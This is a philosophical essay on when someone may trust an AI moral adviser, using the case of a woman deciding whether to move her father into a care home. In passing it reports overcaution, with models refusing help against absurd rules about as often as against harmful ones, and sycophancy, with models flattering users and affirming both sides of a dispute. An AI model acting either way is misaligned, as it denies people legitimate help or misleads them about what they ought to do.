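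Other defeaters cannot be seen in the answer itself. If the woman remembers that she never mentioned the gas, she has a reason to doubt the answer, however good the reasoning looks. She has another if she learns that the company behind the adviser earns money from home-care agencies. Bell also mentions that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please their users, bears on whether we may rely on them. The woman can test for this by putting the case again in a new conversation, writing as if she were her father, or a sister who favoured the move. If the verdict changes with the person who seems to be asking, it is a poor guide to what she ought to do.

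But most adults who use chatbots have already heard that they flatter people and sometimes make things up. This gives the woman some reason for doubt before she asks anything. If that reason is strong enough, only people who know very little about AI advisers can trust them by default, and she will need evidence that hers is usually right about questions like this one.

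## The view that only a track record justifies belief

On the track-record view, the woman is justified in believing her adviser's answer only to the extent that she has evidence that the adviser gets questions like hers right, and her dependence on it is not such evidence.

The view can't apply to every source of belief, because checking a track record already requires perception and memory. A defender therefore has to treat some sources as basic, as Enoch and Schechter do. For moral questions, these must include her own moral judgement, because without it she would have nothing to compare the adviser's answers with. The view can still apply to advisers. Even philosophers who think we may trust other people's word by default can accept it for AI advisers, if what everyone has heard about chatbots is enough to defeat that trust.

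### What a known record is worth

Suppose the adviser answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, and the woman begins with no leaning either way. The adviser is then four times as likely to say that she ought not to move her father if that is true as if it is false. If it says so, her even odds become 4 to 1, a credence of 0.80. If a second adviser is just as reliable, makes unrelated mistakes and gives the same answer, she can multiply her odds by four again.

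Suppose that the second adviser copies the first three times in four and otherwise works the question out for itself. It will agree with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right (75 per cent from copying, plus 80 per cent of the remaining 25) and 80 per cent of the time when the first is wrong (75 per cent from copying, plus 20 per cent of the remaining 25). Its agreement therefore gives her very little evidence that the first is right.

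| What she has heard | Odds that the answer is right | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser's answer | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The same answer from an independent second adviser | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| The same answer from a second adviser that copies the first three times in four | 4.75 to 1 | 0.83 |

About eight such copiers would all have to agree to add as much as one independent adviser. Companies do not usually build chatbots to look up each other's answers, but they train them on much of the same writing, and models that have learned the same mistakes will repeat them. Agreement among three chatbots may therefore be little better as evidence than one chatbot's answer.

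This calculation depends entirely on the figure of 80 per cent and does not include how much she relies on the adviser. She therefore needs a basis for that figure. Even if she had somehow checked twenty answers and found sixteen correct, she could not be sure of it, because an adviser that was right only 60 per cent of the time would do at least that well in about one in twenty such trials.

The track record must also cover the right kind of question. An adviser that answers 80 easy yes-or-no questions with 95 per cent accuracy and 20 hard ones no better than chance has an overall score of 86 per cent. That score overstates its reliability on hard questions, which presumably include whether to override a frightened parent's refusal.

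### Why a moral record is hard to check

If a doctor predicts that a drug will lower the father's blood pressure, a nurse can check by measuring it. But if the adviser says that the woman ought not to move him out of his home, and she doesn't, nothing that happens next will settle whether the advice was right. He may do well, which would show that he was fit enough to stay, but whether he should have stayed also depends on how much his wishes, his safety and her own life count, which no one can measure.

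Any test of a moral adviser therefore has to use moral judgements that somebody already holds. This need not be viciously circular. Instrument makers used to mark a thermometer's level in melting ice and in boiling water, and then trust the scale in between. Agreed moral cases can serve as similar fixed points. If an adviser said that setting fire to a cat was permissible, testers would fail it at once, without needing a theory of ethics.

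However, the agreed answer to a case can be wrong. An adviser tested in 1700 against what most educated Europeans agreed on would have lost marks for condemning slavery. Agreed cases are also mostly easy, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how well the adviser does on the questions people bring to it when they are stuck.

If the woman instead used her own judgement as the test, she would reject the good adviser and keep one that merely agreed with her. On the earlier figures, she is right 70 per cent of the time, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree in 66 cases out of 100. If she counted every disagreement as the adviser's mistake, she would score it at 66 per cent, well below its real accuracy and even below her own. An adviser that simply told her what she already thought would score 100 per cent, though it would be right only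 70 per cent of the time.

Consistency is a better check, because it does not require anyone to know the answers. If two advisers give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 questions out of 100, there are at least 30 mistakes among their 200 answers, and their average accuracy cannot be above 85 per cent. This is only an upper limit, because two advisers that never disagree might both be wrong about everything.

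Someone can also examine the adviser's reasons. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may reach a right answer through sound steps or mere pattern matching, and that a model which is right for the wrong reasons is highly unreliable in new situations. They therefore assessed models' reasoning, including how they work out what a general value such as loyalty requires in a particular case. The openly available models they tested varied a lot and had persistent weaknesses. Examining reasons can help to show whether a good record on familiar cases will carry over to unfamiliar ones. Reasons are weaker evidence if the reasoning a model displays did not produce its answer, which was one of Lu's worries.

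### What people go by

In practice, people seem to pay little attention to an adviser's record. Landes and colleagues ran two studies before the one with absurd reasons. In the first, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after learning it would fetch $300 online. For each dilemma, they read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Selfish advice made people's answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but they found the advice no more persuasive when it carried his name.

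In the second study, 490 people learned first-hand how good an adviser was by trying out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to give useless advice. For example, it told a person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version about 71 points lower out of 100 than the good one. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice on a dilemma that the participants had already answered. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and the researchers found no evidence that a bad record made the advice less persuasive.

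These people might have been weighing the reasons, since an unreliable adviser can still give a good reason. But in the third study, good reasons added no detectable effect to that of a bare recommendation, which counts against this explanation. Among its 663 participants, the bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient, moved them about 7 points the other way, an effect the researchers had not predicted. The researchers suggest that people follow any advice that "seems good enough".

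Three exchanges with a chatbot make a very short record, and someone who has used the same adviser for years may behave differently. The track-record view is also about what people should base their trust on, so it can be right even if they base it on something else. But the findings do give the woman a reason to be suspicious of her own trust, since it may have grown even though the advice was poor.

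Comparisons with a professional ethicist have a related weakness. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) reports a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which people judged GPT-4o's advice to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. If readers are fairly good judges of moral advice, these ratings are some evidence that the advice was good, but readers might also give high ratings to wrong advice that is warm and fluent. According to Scientific American, Christian Terwiesch, who also compared AI advice with the columnist's, believes AI ethics checkers may become as common as spellcheckers. However, ethics checkers have no equivalent of the dictionary against which a spellchecker can be tested.

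### How models do on the partial checks

The results on consistency are not reassuring, at least for cheaper models. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four small or low-cost models 11,565 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. All four chose the same category, out of 70, for only 17.8 per cent of the posts. One post came from a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that weekends with his family were "non-negotiable". One model labelled the problem a violation of her boundaries, while the other three chose more neutral labels, such as family conflict. With 70 labels available, some of this disagreement may be about wording, and models that label a problem differently could still give the same advice. But van Nuenen also cites earlier work that found low agreement between models about everyday dilemmas.

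The models differed from the forum's users too. In cases where most of the users' comments favoured leaving a partner, typically because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as the users did. The models may have been failing people in danger, or they may have been rightly reluctant to recommend ending a relationship after hearing one side of the story. The forum's voting system rewards decisive verdicts, and van Nuenen does not treat its users as the standard of correctness. So although the gap is large and carefully measured, we still need a moral judgement to say who was wrong.

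Sycophancy is easier to count as a fault. Another study that van Nuenen describes found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If each side asks whether it was in the right and the other in the wrong, an adviser that says yes to both has made at least one mistake. An adviser that did this in 40 of 100 disputes would have given at least 40 wrong answers out of 200, even if each answer sounded wise.

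The best recent models look considerably better. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He and his colleagues tested models on 1,000 written cases and found that the models identified much the same morally relevant features whether or not the cases included distracting material.

Lazar also questions a less favourable result. For a test called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed marking schemes for 1,000 cases, and the best models scored between 60 and 70 per cent. But nobody had measured how well philosophers would do on the same task. So Lazar and a colleague had models write marking schemes from the philosophers' instructions. Performance rose as high as 89 per cent by the test's scoring method, and the models' schemes contained fewer ambiguous criteria than the philosophers'.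 Lazar concludes that models can already reason well about a single written case or soon will be able to.

He is less satisfied with how consistent their judgements are with one another. His group built 100 sets of seven statements, each describing something better than the one before, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. A coherent judge should choose later statements in a set more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while a model that had not been through the later stages of training scored 10 per cent. In a different study, OpenAI's models refused to help people get round absurd or unjust rules almost as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. An adviser that does this could have an excellent record on family quarrels and still give bad advice about whether the woman may ignore a care home's pointless rule about visits.

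This is evidence of competence, and the woman would be unreasonable to ignore it. But Lazar's tests are designed to show that an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. He deliberately does not ask whether it is objectively right, because he thinks liberal democracies have to live with deep moral disagreement. Two advisers could therefore both score highly and give her opposite answers.

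The tests also leave out the work of noticing what matters in a situation. Lazar remarks that someone who has summarised a real situation in under 500 words has already done most of that work. In the care-home case the woman did it herself, and she may have left out the gas. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority rely on ready-made scenarios.

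Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting how the people in some population would judge a case from validly deriving a judgement from the principles of a moral theory. A model can do either without the other. A utilitarian, who adds up the harms to everyone, and a Kantian, who refuses to use anyone merely as a means, both care about harm, so showing that a model gives weight to harm does not show which judgement it would reach. Kierans and colleagues find that existing tests mostly measure how well models match human values, and they want experts to build shared data on what each theory implies.

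That would be a useful check on whether an adviser can follow a moral argument through, but it would not show which theory is correct. The woman wants to know whether she may move her father, and an adviser could tell her exactly what Kant would say without answering that question.

### Whether moral truths fit together

We can trust a thermometer between its two fixed points because the liquid in it expands in a regular way. Queloz doubts that moral truths have any comparable regularity. He questions a hope expressed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all truths belong to a fairly simple web, which would let a model trained on patchy and partly false text fill in the gaps and correct the errors.

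This is a reasonable hope in geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a model that had read only one of these facts could work out the other. Queloz takes another example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a grid of nine squares contains a single cross. The facts about where the cross is and isn't are so closely linked that we can recover any one of them from the others.

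Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are many distinct values, that these conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. The father's refusal is a reason not to move him, and the danger from the gas is a reason to move him. Neither fact follows from the other or cancels it. The claims of two conflicting values can both be genuine, whereas if two of our beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. Whichever claim the woman overrides remains afterwards as something to regret or make up for.

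If pluralists are right, a model cannot work out the truth about this father from truths about other fathers the way it can work out where Prague is. Queloz concludes that progress will be harder for models in ethics, without claiming that it is impossible. Pluralism would also make a model's good score on agreed cases weaker evidence that it is right about a disputed one, because the disputed case may depend on a conflict that was absent from the agreed cases.

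Queloz's argument proves less than it may seem to, though. Human advisers face the same disorderly values, and some of them still seem wiser than others. A social worker may learn to handle such cases by meeting hundreds of families, without deriving answers from a system, and a model might learn similarly from written cases. The consistency check also still works, because even if the refusal counts against moving him and the gas counts in favour, it cannot be true both that she ought to move him, all things considered, and that she ought not to.

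Possibly neither of those is true. Queloz draws on Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If the care home and her father's house are on a par, an adviser is mistaken whether it says that she must move him or that she ought not to.

Queloz also thinks that part of the question is the woman's alone. An adviser with a good record might say what is to be done given all the relevant considerations, but she still has to judge what is most important to her here and conclude for herself that this is what she should do. Even if she made it a rule to follow such an adviser, she would have to decide whether to act now or later. That seems right about deciding, but it is not a reason to disbelieve the adviser's answer to the impersonal question, which is the one the truth claim concerns.

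Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argued that the personal nature of deliberation counts against advisers fitted to the user's own values and in favour of generalist ones. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, developed her argument in reply, but added that generalist advisers are limited too, because ethics is not systematic.

The track-record view gives a further reason to agree with Leuenberger. The more closely an adviser mirrors the woman's values, the more often its answers will match hers, and the less that agreement will show about its reliability. Galatolo and colleagues warn that an adviser that takes its principles from the user may become an echo chamber. A generalist adviser can at least give her answers she doesn't expect. It will have less information about what matters most to her, but she can supply that herself.

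### Records on questions with known answers

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful that AI systems could find moral truths. The post places today's models somewhere between most undergraduates and doctoral students in philosophy. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and it discusses ways to tell whether they had succeeded.

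One proposal is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, which then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan depends on our being able to recognise better philosophy than we can produce. Up to a point we obviously can, just as most people can recognise a joke that is better than any they could have made up.

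Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might not lead to the truth. Perhaps the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian would be equally skilled, and the ladder would only produce more brilliant Kantians and utilitarians. Graders can also reward the wrong thing. Lazar says that irrelevant features such as length and style often sway people's ratings of moral analysis. If each generation of graders slightly favoured persuasive answers over true ones, the error could grow with each generation, and humans at the bottom of the ladder would be badly placed to notice.

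Carl Shulman proposed the other main plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers we can check, and then trust the one that did best on questions we cannot check.

Shulman's plan applies the track-record view where a record is available. This would expose some faults, since a system that is overconfident about elections is probably overconfident about ethics. But as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, ethics may also require the right starting intuitions, and success in forecasting may not depend on having them. Two systems might agree on how likely the father is to fall if he stays at home but disagree about how much risk people are entitled to take in their own homes. The plan assumes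 that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones, and there is no track record to support that assumption.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests looking for convergence. If systems that reason in very different ways reach the same moral conclusions, this is evidence that they are tracking the truth, but only to the extent that the systems are independent. Agreement would be much stronger evidence on a point that most of their training text contradicted. For example, if systems trained only on what Europeans wrote before 1700 all concluded that slavery was an abomination, it would be hard to say that they were merely repeating their training text.

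### Trust without understanding

Suppose the woman somehow gets excellent evidence that her adviser is right about questions like hers 95 per cent of the time, and she believes its answer for that reason alone. Many philosophers would still think something was wrong. Landes and colleagues give the example of believing that eating meat is immoral solely because your best friend, your priest or an ethics professor says so. They cite the philosopher Alison Hills, who connects moral deference with a lack of moral growth and understanding. The woman believes that she ought not to move her father, but she does not understand why. Voinea, Landes and Uszkai quote Shannon Vallor's view that acting morally takes "considerable interpretive effort" and attention to what matters in the situation. The woman has left that effort to her adviser.

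This is a real loss, but it doesn't make her belief less justified. We are justified in believing physicists about electrons because they are reliable on the subject, even though most of us could not follow their reasoning. Reliability supports moral beliefs in the same way, so her credence should be 0.95 whether or not she can follow the adviser's reasoning. Someone who thinks she should understand her father's case is asking for something other than a belief that is likely to be true.

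However, not understanding the adviser's answer can leave her worse off later, because its record supports only that answer to the facts as she described them at the time. Suppose the answer depended on her father still being safe on his own, and two months later he begins to leave the gas on. Unless she understood why the adviser gave that answer, she may go on believing it after the evidence for it has gone. She also won't know how to answer related questions, such as whether she may take him to the home for a fortnight while she has an operation.

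Understanding can justify a belief even when the adviser has no track record, so the track-record view holds only for beliefs that rest on the adviser's word. Suppose a woman's father refuses to leave his home, and the adviser asks her whether he has ever said what should happen if he became a danger to other people. She remembers him saying that he would rather leave than put the neighbours at risk, and can now see for herself that his refusal may not be his final view. It makes no difference whether the adviser is usually right, because she is relying on her own memory and her own judgement of how much his remark counts.

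People can't always tell whether they believe something because of an adviser's reasons or because the adviser said it. The participants who followed advice without needing its reasons had still read them, and might well have said that the reasons persuaded them. The woman could test her own belief by explaining to her brother why their father should stay where he is, without mentioning that she asked an AI. If she runs out of things to say after the first sentence, her belief probably rests on the adviser's word, and she needs to know how often the adviser is right.
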